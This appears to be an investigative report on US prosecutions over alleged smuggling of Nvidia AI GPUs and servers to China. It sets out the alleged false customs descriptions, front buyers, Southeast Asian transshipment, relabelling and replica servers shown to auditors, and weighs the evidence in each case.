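| Lui's order, January 2024 | Servers with export-controlled GPUs | The same | Malaysia |

The packing list for Lui's servers was accurate, as far as the published allegations go. Exporters could lawfully send such servers to Malaysia at the time, so describing them truthfully did not contradict the story that the servers would stay there.

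In early 2025 an exporter could also have shipped H200s to a genuine Canadian user without a licence, so the smugglers did not need to call the GPUs "adapters" to enter "no license required" on the declarations. The false description hid what the goods were from anyone who might have wondered why they were going to an air freight facility. O'Neill wrote that smugglers commonly disguise the type and origin of goods to avoid inspection.

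The classification field was blank on all the Canadian declarations. O'Neill regards this as a tactic for hiding what a shipment contains and a sign that it may go on to another country. Anyone reading the declarations could have noticed the blank field and looked up the address of the exporter, a Colorado company. Agents who visited the address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. They could not identify a valid bank account or any business activity for it. A web search for Sandkyan, the name on the substitute labels, found no such brand.

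Agents made these checks after learning about the New Jersey warehouse. By then, the New York shipping company that filed the declarations had used the adapter descriptions for about two months, since 12 March 2025. The affidavits do not mention any earlier questions from customs about the blank field or the exporter.

The three pallets for Hong Kong went out in the same period. Their papers openly named the Hong Kong logistics company as the final consignee. H100s or H200s sent there would have needed a licence, so the description of the goods mattered much more than it did for Canada. The shipper's invoice listed 23 pieces. O'Neill believes they were Nvidia GPUs because the papers described them as they did other disguised shipments, but the pallets had left before agents found the records. The inference is reasonable, though weaker than the evidence from the boxes agents opened in New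 Jersey.

Hsu's February 2025 shipment is an exception, because agents stopped it on its way out of the country. The baseboards they took in Atlanta had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. It is unclear from the article whether the faulty papers led agents to the shipment or agents noticed the faults afterwards.

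### One pallet, two descriptions

The 85 A100s in the Yuan case were worth about $663,000, much less than the other orders. Agents could follow the paperwork almost day by day because an employee of Yuan's Virginia company was secretly giving them information and photographs.

The GPUs left the company's office on 2 June 2025. Agents found them the next day in a New Jersey warehouse whose staff said they handled only imports. They were now labeled "Contactor controllers" (a contactor is a heavy-duty electrical switch, used for example to start motors). The packing slip listed a company in Germany as the recipient and had the same Colorado address as the exports to Canada. An employee of a Shenzhen technology company, whose name was also on the shipping documents for Canada, had registered the German company through a German consulate in China, according to Fox.

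The paperwork changed after the agents' visit. By 6 June the pallet was booked to fly to Taiwan, with a Massachusetts retailer of Nvidia products listed as the shipper. The commodity description still referred to contactor controllers, but the invoice, packing list and air waybills listed 85 "PCIE Modules", parts that plug into a standard socket inside a computer. Fox notes that such modules often fall under EAR99, a catch-all category for goods that seldom need a licence.

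Someone comparing the papers could have noticed the problem without opening a box, because a motor switch and a computer module are different products. Counting the items would not have revealed it, because the papers listed 85 items in 26 boxes, and agents who opened the 26 boxes on 10 June found 85 A100s.

When BIS asked the freight forwarder for documents about the shipment, the forwarder had none. The Shenzhen employee then told colleagues that he had given it two, including a "PCIE Module Catalogue".

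A false declaration may reveal little about the person who filed it. Staff at the New York shipping company told agents that someone in Hong Kong had directed the Canadian shipments, and neither affidavit alleges that the company knew what the shipments contained. The Massachusetts retailer's name on the later papers does not prove that the retailer wrote or approved the description, especially since other companies' names had appeared on the same pallet days before.

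The alleged lies were about what the goods were, who owned them and where they were going. Neither affidavit accuses anyone of understating the goods' value, another common form of customs fraud.

### Vaguer allegations in the Geng and Ho cases

Prosecutors allege that Geng and Yang's company, ALX Solutions, sent a "falsely labeled" shipment in December 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) quotes prosecutors as saying that the label described "GPUs subject to federal laws and regulations". That description also fits restricted GPUs, so it is unclear why prosecutors call it false. They may mean that the papers described a less restricted type of GPU, since many goods subject to federal regulations need no licence. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the shipment contained GPUs that needed a licence for China,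 and that neither the defendants nor their company had applied for one.

If that reading is right, the false description was more accurate than "adapters" was. An officer who opened the boxes expecting GPUs would have found them, and would have had to check the model to discover the lie.

In the Ho case, a senior Justice Department official accused the defendants of "falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts, and misleading U.S. authorities" (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). This prosecutor's summary does not specify whom each document was meant to deceive. A fake contract can be used to support a false customs declaration, give a bank a reason for a payment, or satisfy an investigator who later asks for records.

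### Paperwork for the investigators

Yuan and his colleagues allegedly planned to create that last kind of document. In May 2025 agents took about $30 million worth of GPUs and servers from the network that used the New Jersey warehouse. On 3 June BIS sent a detention notice to a lawyer who said he represented the owner. Fox alleges that within three days, people connected with Yuan's company and the Hong Kong logistics company were discussing which buyer to put on the papers.

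One of them suggested wording for the end-user forms. The end user for the GPU modules would be "USA", with the goods held in stock for maintenance. The end user for the servers would be "local services, computing power rental", for research on subjects such as electric vehicles and healthcare. None of these entries included a company's name, so a seller following BIS's guidance would have had to ask for one.

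A longer document, which one of Yuan's superiors posted on 6 June, listed the problems with the story. It discussed whether to claim that Yuan's company had bought the equipment from a second Colorado company or from a company in Singapore. It called the Colorado company "actually a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS" and suggested building it a simple website. It warned that naming the Singapore company might lead investigators to that company's bank transfers. Contracts, purchase orders and invoices were missing, and the document said they would have to be filled in once a version of events had been chosen.

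To present Yuan's company as the original buyer, the group would also have needed papers showing a purchase before the company became involved. The document dated the original purchase orders between 3 March and 7 May and the invoices between 30 April and 9 May. Fox dates Yuan's part in the conspiracy from 21 May, after agents had first removed the goods.

In a voice note on 7 June, Yuan told his superior that BIS wanted the invoice and proof of payment, and that if his company became the customer, the "time is wrong" on some of the documents. He asked whether manipulating them wouldn't be "quite obvious".

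The planning document is better evidence of knowledge than a false customs form, because it records a discussion of which story to tell and what was wrong with it. Yuan's position is less clear. Fox takes the voice note to mean that the inconsistencies would reveal that Yuan's company was not the real customer, which suggests that Yuan knew the story was untrue. But Yuan also objected to the plan, and had told a colleague in a message on 28 May that their response should be "based on the facts". A jury could conclude either that he was trying to improve the lie or that he was trying to talk his superiors out of it.

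## Front buyers, split orders and Southeast Asian consignees

In most of the charged cases, prosecutors say the order was placed and the end-user statement signed by a front buyer, a company that orders in its own name for a hidden customer. Some front buyers were also pass-through companies, which take delivery and send the goods on. Either kind leaves records outside the scheme, with the registrar that lists its owners, the banks that move its money and the carriers that collect its freight.

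### A real estate company in Tampa

The front buyer in the Ho case was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that Ho and Li owned and controlled. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it never took part in a real estate transaction. Citing the indictment, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Ho, Li and Chen allegedly found customers in China who wanted Nvidia GPUs, then placed orders through Janford and a second American company, which the indictment does not name. One of their suppliers was Raymond, who owned an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia products.

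Tom's Hardware identifies the distributor as Bitworks and reports that the company bought the hardware legally before selling it to Janford. If Raymond knew where the GPUs were going, as prosecutors allege, Janford did not have to mislead him, and its name mattered more to the other vendors, the banks and anyone who read the export papers.

The company's name was a poor disguise, because anyone who saw it beside a description of the goods could have noticed the mismatch. Greg Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, asked what a realty company was doing "sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand", according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Prosecutors say the receivers in both countries were also fronts.

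The alleged conspirators received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The hardware was probably worth more than that, although Tom's Hardware treats the sum as its total value. The A100s in the Yuan case were worth about $7,800 each, and at that price the 400 that Janford's owners allegedly exported would come to $3.1 million. Agents also stopped 50 H200s, worth more than $1 million at the price Hsu paid, and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. Either the customers had not yet paid for everything or some of the money came another way.

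Prosecutors have also charged the four with money laundering. Under US law, sending money into the country to promote a crime such as smuggling can count as laundering even if the money came from a lawful source. A payment from the hidden customer can therefore be grounds for a separate charge as well as evidence of who the customer was.

### Hao Global's orders from Lenovo

Hsu's customers, two Chinese companies, sent money to Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan, according to The Wire China. Hao Global then paid Lenovo. Lenovo was therefore dealing with a customer in Texas and would not normally have seen where that customer's money came from.

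The buyer behind Hsu's second order was Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company that he concealed by naming a Thai end user. Fortune Global was founded in 2020, and on paper Wang Lei owns all of it. The Wire China found signs that Shengda Global Service Technology, a Shenzhen logistics company, actually controls it. Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers described the company in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary.

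These clues make a connection likely but do not prove who owns the company. Shengda did not answer the magazine's questions, but after receiving them, its English website and Fortune Global's website went offline. Neither company is an obvious end user for thousands of GPUs, so the chips may have been meant for another customer.

The order itself is the best-documented purchase in any of the cases:

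| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million |
| 17 January 2025 | Hsu paid Lenovo $1.5 million as a deposit on a $55.6 million order |
| February 2025 | Hsu arranged to collect the first 32 baseboards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina; agents detained them in Atlanta |

The full order was for 300 baseboards holding 2,400 GPUs (800 H100s and 1,600 H200s). The average price was about $23,000 per GPU, close to what Hsu had paid in his first order.

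Each January payment would have looked ordinary on its own. Lenovo received a deposit from a customer, and Hao Global received money from a company in Hong Kong. Hao Global's bank could see both payments, but a legitimate reseller might also pass a customer's deposit to a supplier two days later. The matching payments show that Hsu was using the Hong Kong company's money, which contradicts what he told Lenovo about the Thai AI company. A bank would not have known that without seeing his statement to Lenovo.

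Most of the GPUs Hsu agreed to buy were not in these two orders. The first order was for 60 baseboards, or at most 480 GPUs, so the two orders together account for fewer than 3,000 of the 7,000 or more GPUs in his plea agreement, and about $66 million of the $160 million. The Wire China does not describe the remaining purchases.

Hao Global was one of at least two suppliers to the New York network that Hsu turned to after Atlanta. Investigators found five shipments of Nvidia chips to the network's warehouses, and the pallets in two of them came from a vendor in Massachusetts.

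### Whether splitting the order was a disguise

Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with the 32 baseboards. Splitting a payment can be a way to conceal it. For example, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and deliberately breaking a sum into smaller deposits to avoid that report is a crime called structuring.

The Lenovo order does not fit that pattern. Lenovo agreed to the split and knew the total, so Hsu could not have been hiding the order's size from the seller. Splitting the order could not have avoided an export declaration either, because a single baseboard cost about $185,000, far above the $2,500 filing threshold.

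The Wire China describes splitting the order as a term of the sale and reports no allegation that Hsu used it to conceal anything. It could have been an ordinary way to limit the seller's risk. The deposit was less than 3% of the full price, but about a quarter of the $5.9 million that the first 32 baseboards would have cost at the average price. Lenovo may also have had too few in stock to deliver 300 at once.

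Whatever the reason for the split, it meant that agents in Atlanta detained 256 GPUs instead of 2,400, and that the carrier and customs handled a much smaller shipment than the full order. Those effects would have been useful to a smuggler, but they are not evidence that Hsu asked for the split.

Several other cases involve repeated shipments. In the Ho case, prosecutors describe four exports. The first two carried the 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025, and the later two involved different hardware, so this looks more like a series of purchases than one divided order. Prosecutors also have a legal reason to count shipments, because each unlicensed export can be a separate offence.

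In the Zheng case, the purchase order for 232 servers may have been part of the order for 750. The 27 servers that Lui allegedly sent to Kuala Lumpur cost $7.6 million, and reaching the $300 million in the charges would take about forty shipments of that size. That suggests there were many shipments, but it does not show that anyone split an order to hide it.

Prosecutors allege that the buyers made false statements about the goods and the end users, which would have been false regardless of shipment size. They do not appear to call splitting orders a deception in any of these cases.

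### Company-1 and its $2.5 billion of servers

The main buyer in the Liaw case, Company-1, was a much larger company with an established relationship with the manufacturer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang, who were on the manufacturer's staff, worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed Company-1 executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. Hsu, by contrast, had to deceive Lenovo from outside the company.

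Company-1's payments passed through banks in New York, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. Those payments probably help explain why prosecutors in Manhattan brought a case about a California manufacturer and an Asian buyer. The summary does not identify who gave Company-1 the money.

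The purchases were too large to escape the manufacturer's notice. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg article that the Malaysian newspaper carried, gives the sequence in the indictment:

- In the quarter ending June 2024, Company-1 brought the manufacturer nearly $100 million in revenue. At one point it was the manufacturer's eleventh most profitable customer.
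- In October 2024 the rapid growth led the manufacturer to audit Company-1 and pause shipments.
- In April 2025 compliance staff paused shipments again, but soon lifted the hold.
- In August 2025 they ordered another review. Several days after the auditors' visit, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, which was still in force in March 2026.

The manufacturer's compliance staff had doubts at least ten months before the government intervened. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, soon after the second pause. That total, from about three weeks, was more than five times the quarterly revenue that had helped prompt the first audit.

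A company that buys so many servers for its own use needs somewhere to run them. If each server cost between $270,000 and $500,000, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 5,000 to 9,000 of them, and running them all would take at least 50 megawatts. BIS advises sellers to ask whether the buyer's site can house the machines. According to Nonpro Archive, prosecutors allege that Chang helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. But a lease names a building and a landlord, which an investigator can check. When auditors came to see the servers, the conspirators allegedly showed them replicas in Company-1's warehouses.

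Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's anonymous sources identified it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company, and said the Chinese technology company Alibaba was among the final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON, whose website listed a disconnected telephone number. A worker in OBON's office building confirmed that its employees worked there but would not give contact details.

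Besides the anonymous sources, import records provide some evidence for the identification. Bloomberg examined records compiled by the company Big Trade Data. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause, rose steeply in April and May 2025, and slowed again before the August review. The indictment describes the same pattern in Company-1's purchases.

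The spring surge could have an innocent explanation. The AI Diffusion Rule was about to require permits for sales to Thailand, and a genuine Thai buyer would also have wanted its servers before the deadline. OBON also had a public reason to buy some servers, since it had announced in May 2024 that it would install Nvidia machines in a small Bangkok data centre to launch a national cloud service called Siam AI. Siam AI is now a separate company and says it had no part in the alleged smuggling.

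### Shao's companies and the orders for Megaspeed

The manufacturer's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr. In the December 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that Liaw nevertheless kept working with Shao to obtain servers for Megaspeed and its customers in China. Shao allegedly used his own companies as fronts, placing orders through them to hide who the servers were for.

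Shao also financed the purchases and coordinated the onward shipments to China, according to the Justice Department statement quoted in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). If that is right, a bank tracing the payments back from the manufacturer would have reached Shao before it reached Megaspeed.

According to prosecutors, Liaw learned from Sun that Megaspeed could not get through the manufacturer's compliance checks and so was not a customer. Liaw later allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, which would have added another intermediary. Inquisitr does not name the Japanese company or report whether it placed the order.

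Sales to Singapore generally did not need a licence then, so Megaspeed's address did not prevent the sale. The alleged front had to get the order past the manufacturer's own hold and hide the final destination from the government. A hold stops orders placed in the named customer's name, but staff can apply it to someone else's order only after they discover the connection.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Prosecutors allege that in July 2025, Liaw urged Shao to order 256 more servers.

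In the indictment, Megaspeed is both a buyer and a link to buyers in China. The U.S. Department of Justice says the defendants diverted servers "on behalf of, among others, Megaspeed and its customers". Prosecutors say the buyers in China included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. An Associated Press report, carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), called the indictment the Trump administration's "most definitive allegation to date" that Megaspeed had facilitated smuggling. Journalists had investigated the company well before the indictment.

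The indictment charges Shao, Liaw and Chang, but not Megaspeed. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of direct involvement, according to Oreskovic.

Huang told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to find out whether it had. He also testified that Nvidia had difficulty controlling diversion because it probably involved Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer".

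That phrase fits the alleged Japanese plan quite closely. Nvidia sold to the server manufacturer, which would have sold to the Japanese company, which would have sold to Shao, who was buying for Megaspeed. The Chinese users would have been further down the chain. Even so, Liaw, who worked for the manufacturer, allegedly knew who the real buyer was.

### Who paid and who received

The table below lists the buyers alongside the payers and receivers. The entries are allegations, except those for Hsu, which come from a guilty plea and related court papers.

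| Case | Buyer | Source of the money | First destination | Next destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | Janford Realtor and another US company | Wire transfers from China | Front groups in Malaysia and Thailand | China |
| Geng | ALX Solutions | Companies in Hong Kong and China | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | China |
| Hsu, first order | Hao Global | Chinese customer, through intermediaries | Singapore | Hong Kong |
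| Hsu, second order | Hao Global | Fortune Global (deposit) | None; stopped in Atlanta | None |
| Lui | Lui | Two Malaysian shipping companies | Kuala Lumpur | China |
| Liaw, March charges | Company-1 | Not disclosed | Taiwan, then Company-1 in Southeast Asia | China |
| Liaw, December charges | Shao's companies | Shao | Not reported | China |

The company that receives exported goods usually pays for them. In the Geng case, prosecutors allege that ALX Solutions sent its goods to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, which did not appear to pay for them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. To notice the mismatch, an investigator had to compare the consignees in customs records with the payers in bank records.

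The payments to Lui's company were less obviously out of place. They came from Malaysia, where the servers went, so the bank transfers and shipping papers showed the same country. The only mismatch was the payers' line of business.

Freight forwarders often serve as consignees for customers who lack their own warehouse or customs agent, so BIS treats a forwarder's address as a reason to ask who the final user is, not as proof of diversion.

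### What a stop in a third country hides

A stop in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand made an illegal export to China look like a lawful sale, because exports to those countries generally needed no licence until November 2026. It also meant that different people knew different parts of the route. An American forwarder needed to know only the first consignee, and a second forwarder could collect the goods in Malaysia without seeing the seller's end-user statement. US investigators need records from the third country to connect the two journeys, and they usually have to ask its government for them or find copies elsewhere.

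Hong Kong cannot serve this purpose in the same way, because US rules treat it as part of China. In November 2024 a logistics company collected the baseboards in Hsu's first shipment from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, drove them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. The stop in Singapore kept Hong Kong from being the first foreign destination, but the same company handled the whole journey and could have had records of both flights.

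The three pallets that left for Hong Kong in March 2025 took a direct route and relied on the false description of the goods as "adapters." Lui's alleged shipment relied on the stop in Malaysia, and the exports to Canada in the Gong and Yuan cases allegedly combined a false description with an indirect route.

The stop in Taiwan in the Liaw case needs a different explanation because the site there belonged to the manufacturer, though a Justice Department official spoke of "convoluted transshipment schemes". Servers assembled in the United States often went there before Company-1 received them in Southeast Asia. A manufacturer with a large operation in Taiwan might send a genuine customer's order the same way. The manufacturer would also have had its own records of the servers' journey to Company-1. It lost track of the servers only after that, when Company-1 allegedly hired a shipping and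 logistics company to repack them and send them to China.

Some traces remain in the third country. Its customs service may record the goods on arrival, as Thailand's did with OBON's imports. Someone may mention the second shipment in writing, as in the email to a Malaysian official in the Lui case.

Import records can show that servers reached Bangkok, but not that anyone sent them on. To prove that someone did, prosecutors need export papers, messages or a witness who helped arrange the onward shipment. Sun could be such a witness in the Liaw case.

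## Relabelled chips, unmarked boxes and dummy servers

In two of the cases, prosecutors describe attempts to deceive people who might open the boxes or ask to see the machines, when a false invoice or end-user statement would offer little protection. In the Gong case, workers allegedly covered Nvidia's name on GPUs before they left the United States. In the Liaw case, the conspirators allegedly moved servers into plain boxes for shipment to China and put replicas in warehouses in Southeast Asia for inspectors to find.

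### Sandkyan labels in New Jersey

The relabelling took place between the sale and the export. An American logistics company received the pallets for a Chinese logistics company, stored them, and sent them by lorry to the New York shipping company that filed the "adapter" declarations. A representative of the American company told O'Neill and his colleagues that the orders it received usually gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions. Such paperwork normally also describes the contents.

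Whenever a shipment arrived, the Chinese company sent "engineers" to the warehouse to test and inspect it. The cover story was plausible, since a buyer might want to test expensive electronics before sending them abroad. The representative attended at least one session and saw that the goods were marked "Nvidia". Photographs from the representative show the engineers working on at least four pallets of what appear to be Nvidia baseboards.

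Agents interviewed the representative on 10 May 2025. They learned that 14 pallets were in the company's warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey, that 26 more were on the way, and that two engineers were due on 12 May.

An undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse that day. He watched two men open boxes of baseboards, remove Nvidia labels and apply preprinted ones marked "SANDKYAN". One of the men told him in Mandarin that they had to cover all the original Nvidia labels for "export purposes". The agent said he had thought they were there to test the products. The man answered that the products had no problems, and that they should not discuss what the export problems were.

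The undercover agent returned with a colleague on 13 May. All the pallets from the previous day now had Sandkyan labels. Someone had put new tape over the tamper-evident tape on the boxes and added outer labels that read "Adapter Group" and "Made in Taiwan", with new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. More pallets had arrived, including servers with A100 baseboards. Agents detained all the GPUs and moved them to a government-controlled warehouse. The detained goods, including other equipment, were worth more than $30 million. At 10:44 that night Gong allegedly told two workers to "continue tomorrow", so he may not yet have known that agents had taken the goods.

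### What the labels could hide

The outer labels used the same words as the export declarations, so a carrier or customs officer who compared the two would have found that they matched. The inner labels were meant to deceive anyone who opened the box. In the workers' group chat, someone with the username "4.32" asked for the measurements of a GPU so that one label could cover the barcode and another the Nvidia trademark. On 7 May a member posted a photograph of a baseboard with eight Sandkyan labels, presumably one for each GPU.

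The group worked quickly, finishing 60 units on 29 April. O'Neill takes these to be baseboards, which would have been worth about $11 million at the prices Hsu paid.

A baseboard with eight large GPUs looks nothing like an ordinary adapter, and an officer who had seen such a baseboard before would probably have recognised it despite the label. The deception therefore relied on officers leaving the boxes closed or identifying the contents from the stickers. The workers also stuck some labels over Nvidia's product codes instead of removing the codes. Investigators who peeled those labels off may have been able to match the codes to sales records, although O'Neill does not describe doing so.

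The labels were not always consistent. On 8 May the user "4.32" gave the text of the new labels as "Adapter Module", made in China. Five days later, agents saw boxes labelled "Adapter Group", from Taiwan. The two versions may have been for different shipments. The maker did not exist, so an officer could not have checked either description against its catalogue.

### Which defendant prosecutors accuse

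Prosecutors accuse Gong of directing the relabelling. The U.S. Department of Justice announced his and Yuan's arrests together with Hsu's guilty plea, which may explain why many press reports blur the three men's roles. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) reports that a smuggling network made up of Hsu's business and several warehouses replaced the labels. The Dallas Express' *Houston man pleads guilty in 160m Nvidia AI chip smuggling ring* goes further and attributes the Sandkyan mislabelling to "the trio".

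| Person | Role in handling the goods | Accused of directing the relabelling? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Bought GPUs and falsified shipping papers with others | No | Guilty plea |
| Gong | Hired workers, sent them to warehouses and told them to replace labels | Yes | Complaint; he pleaded not guilty |
| Yuan | Recruited people to inspect GPUs that already had false labels | No | Complaint; he pleaded not guilty |

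According to O'Neill, GPUs that Hsu's company bought reached a New York warehouse of the same American logistics company on 15 March 2025. Engineers came whenever a shipment arrived, so they probably relabelled some of the GPUs that Hsu had supplied. The Wire China reports that the workers systematically opened shipments from Lenovo, which sold Hsu the GPUs. But the Justice Department's summary of Hsu's plea mentions false paperwork, not labels, and does not suggest that he hired or instructed the workers.

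The undercover agent's account is strong evidence that the relabelling happened, but it does not identify who ordered it. To establish who did, O'Neill relies mainly on one of the two men from the warehouse, whom he calls Engineer-1. Engineer-1 said that he had relabelled boxes for Gong four or five times, that Gong paid him in cash or by cheque, and that he drove to the warehouses in Gong's vehicle. He said Gong never explained the purpose of the work.

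The group chat supports this witness's account. Gong allegedly added him to the chat on 2 April, asked a minute later who was free to "go stick labels", and sent the Secaucus address before several of the jobs. Defence lawyers could still attack his credibility, because he first spoke to agents after his arrest on 29 May for entering the country illegally and may have hoped for leniency.

If the allegations are true, Gong supplied and managed the workers, while other people decided what the labels should look like. The labels and boxes were already in the warehouse when Engineer-1 arrived, and "4.32" referred to a "client" who had posted some of them. The name of a second group chat included the words "New York Equipment Label Changing Service" and the name of the Hong Kong logistics company. The Wire China identifies Gong as a former IBM engineer whose company provides IT services to internet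 cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses.

### The owners' own inspection

The agents had quietly removed the goods, and the people waiting for delivery believed thieves had taken them, according to The Wire China. On 20 May someone linked to Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company, offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the goods, but wanted a team to check them before paying.

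Yuan allegedly organised that team, which included at least four employees of Asiacom Americas, the Virginia company he helped to run. BIS let the inspectors into its warehouse on 27 May and watched them on surveillance cameras. The inspectors opened the Sandkyan boxes and compared the contents with photographs showing Nvidia labels. Someone linked to the group then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. When the smugglers came back the next day with three articulated lorries, agents openly detained the goods.

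Because of the relabelling, the buyers could not tell from the outside of a Sandkyan box whether it held the GPUs they had lost, so the inspectors had to look inside. The photographs are also strong evidence that whoever provided them knew what the boxes contained, but weaker evidence of what each inspector knew, since an inspector may have received them without an explanation.

### Unmarked boxes on the way to China

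In the Liaw case, after Company-1 received servers in Southeast Asia, a logistics company it had hired allegedly moved them from the manufacturer's boxes to unmarked ones to hide the contents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors say Company-1 consulted the defendants about the repackaging.

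A plain box hides less than a false label, which gives carriers and customs officers a wrong description to rely on. With a plain box, they still need papers to learn what is inside, though people who only see or move the box can't tell that it contains an AI server. The Justice Department does not report how the papers for this last journey described the goods, or whether anyone changed the labels on the servers themselves.

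Repackaging would also have left thousands of the manufacturer's boxes in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the conspirators later packed replica servers in the manufacturer's boxes, but they do not say whether those boxes had held the real servers.

### Pressure on the compliance staff

The replicas had to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, who had paused Company-1's orders twice before the August 2025 audit. Prosecutors allege that the people who wanted the servers to ship responded to the pauses by pressing colleagues to lift them and by producing evidence that Company-1 was a real end user.

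Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted and to undermine the reviews, according to Nonpro Archive's summary of the March indictment. The summary does not describe Liaw's individual steps, but his position would have given him influence. He had co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development, so a compliance officer who held up Company-1's orders was blocking sales that a director wanted. A senior manager can get a hold lifted by arguing for it or overruling staff, without deceiving anyone.

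Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped to produce false leases. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reports that this auditor was used to avoid scrutiny of the data centres where the servers were supposed to be.

It is unclear what "friendly" means here. The auditor may have taken a bribe, known about the scheme, or had a reputation for asking few questions. Neither DIGITIMES nor Nonpro Archive identifies the auditor or the auditor's employer, and prosecutors have charged only Liaw, Chang, Sun and Shao.

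The leases answered a different objection, that Company-1 was buying more servers than it could house. Compliance staff could read a lease without visiting the building, but it did not show that the building had enough electricity or held any of the servers.

The leases suggested that Company-1 had somewhere to run its servers, but auditors found the supposed servers in storage. Customers often receive servers before the power and cooling are ready, so storage alone is not suspicious. But servers lose value as newer models appear, and a company with enough space would normally want to install them quickly. By December 2025, any servers that had arrived in the spring would have been in their boxes for more than six months.

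### Thousands of replicas for the auditors

The dummy servers were non-working replicas. The conspirators allegedly placed thousands of them where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping the servers it had bought, after the real ones had gone to China. The Justice Department published photographs of some that stood in a rented warehouse during the manufacturer's audit in August 2025.

Thousands of replicas would have stood in for a large part of Company-1's estimated 5,000 to 9,000 servers. Officials have been less clear about how many real servers went to China. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" in the U.S. Department of Justice's Washington announcement, but only of "significant quantities" in the New York prosecutors' version. Hundreds is probably too low, because at $270,000 to $500,000 each, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025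 would have numbered about 1,000 to 1,900.

Prosecutors have not said who made the replicas, what they cost or what was inside them. An empty metal case would have been far cheaper than a server, but also much lighter. If the makers added weight or dummy parts, the replicas could have passed a closer inspection.

Several days after the audit, BIS requested a hold on Company-1's shipments. The replicas may have failed to convince the auditors, or BIS may have acted on information from elsewhere. The published allegations do not include the auditors' conclusions.

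### The hair dryer and the serial numbers

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification of Company-1's purchases. The conspirators allegedly reused some of the replicas at a warehouse Company-1 rented.

This time the preparations included the serial numbers. Sun and a man whom prosecutors call Broker-1 allegedly unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the replicas, and then put the replicas back in the manufacturer's boxes. Warm air softens many adhesives, so a sticker is more likely to come off in one piece and be reusable.

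Prosecutors do not say where the stickers came from. Some may have come from the real servers or their boxes, and others may have been copies. Prosecutors also do not explain why replicas that had already been through one audit needed different labels. The Commerce Department may have asked to see other servers listed in the manufacturer's records, with different serial numbers.

Inspectors use serial numbers to match machines to sales records, but a matching sticker doesn't prove that the object it's on is the machine that was sold. The table below lists what an inspector would learn from a replica with the right sticker.

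| Check | What the inspector would find |
|---|---|
| Count the boxes | The expected number |
| Read the labels on a box | The manufacturer's name and an expected serial number |
| Open the box and read the sticker on the machine | The same serial number |
| Photograph the machine | Something that looks like a server, with the right number |
| Remove the machine's cover | Unknown, because prosecutors have not described the inside |
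| Switch it on | Nothing, because the replicas did not work |

The replicas could therefore pass an inspection in which people only counted machines, read labels and took photographs. Prosecutors have not published the list of checks that either set of inspectors made, so it is unclear whether anyone tried to open or start a machine. Inspectors had a reason not to try starting one in a storage warehouse, because few people would expect a server to be running there, and one with eight GPUs can draw about ten kilowatts, far more than an ordinary wall socket supplies.

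Testing even one machine at random would have been a much stronger check than reading a thousand stickers. Software on a running server can report the number and model of its GPUs, and usually their electronic serial numbers, which cannot be moved to another machine the way stickers can.

AsiaOne reports that Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce Department officer during the inspection. Even with the replicas in place, someone had to explain why so many expensive machines were in storage. The department already had doubts about the customer, since BIS had asked for the hold on Company-1's shipments about four months earlier.

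Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and Broker-1 preparing the objects, and the Justice Department released still images of both men beside large boxes. The department has not said who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. If investigators have identified the men correctly, the footage is better evidence than most that prosecutors have described in these cases, because it shows the preparation itself. The footage does not show whether Liaw, who was not in the published images, knew about the preparations.

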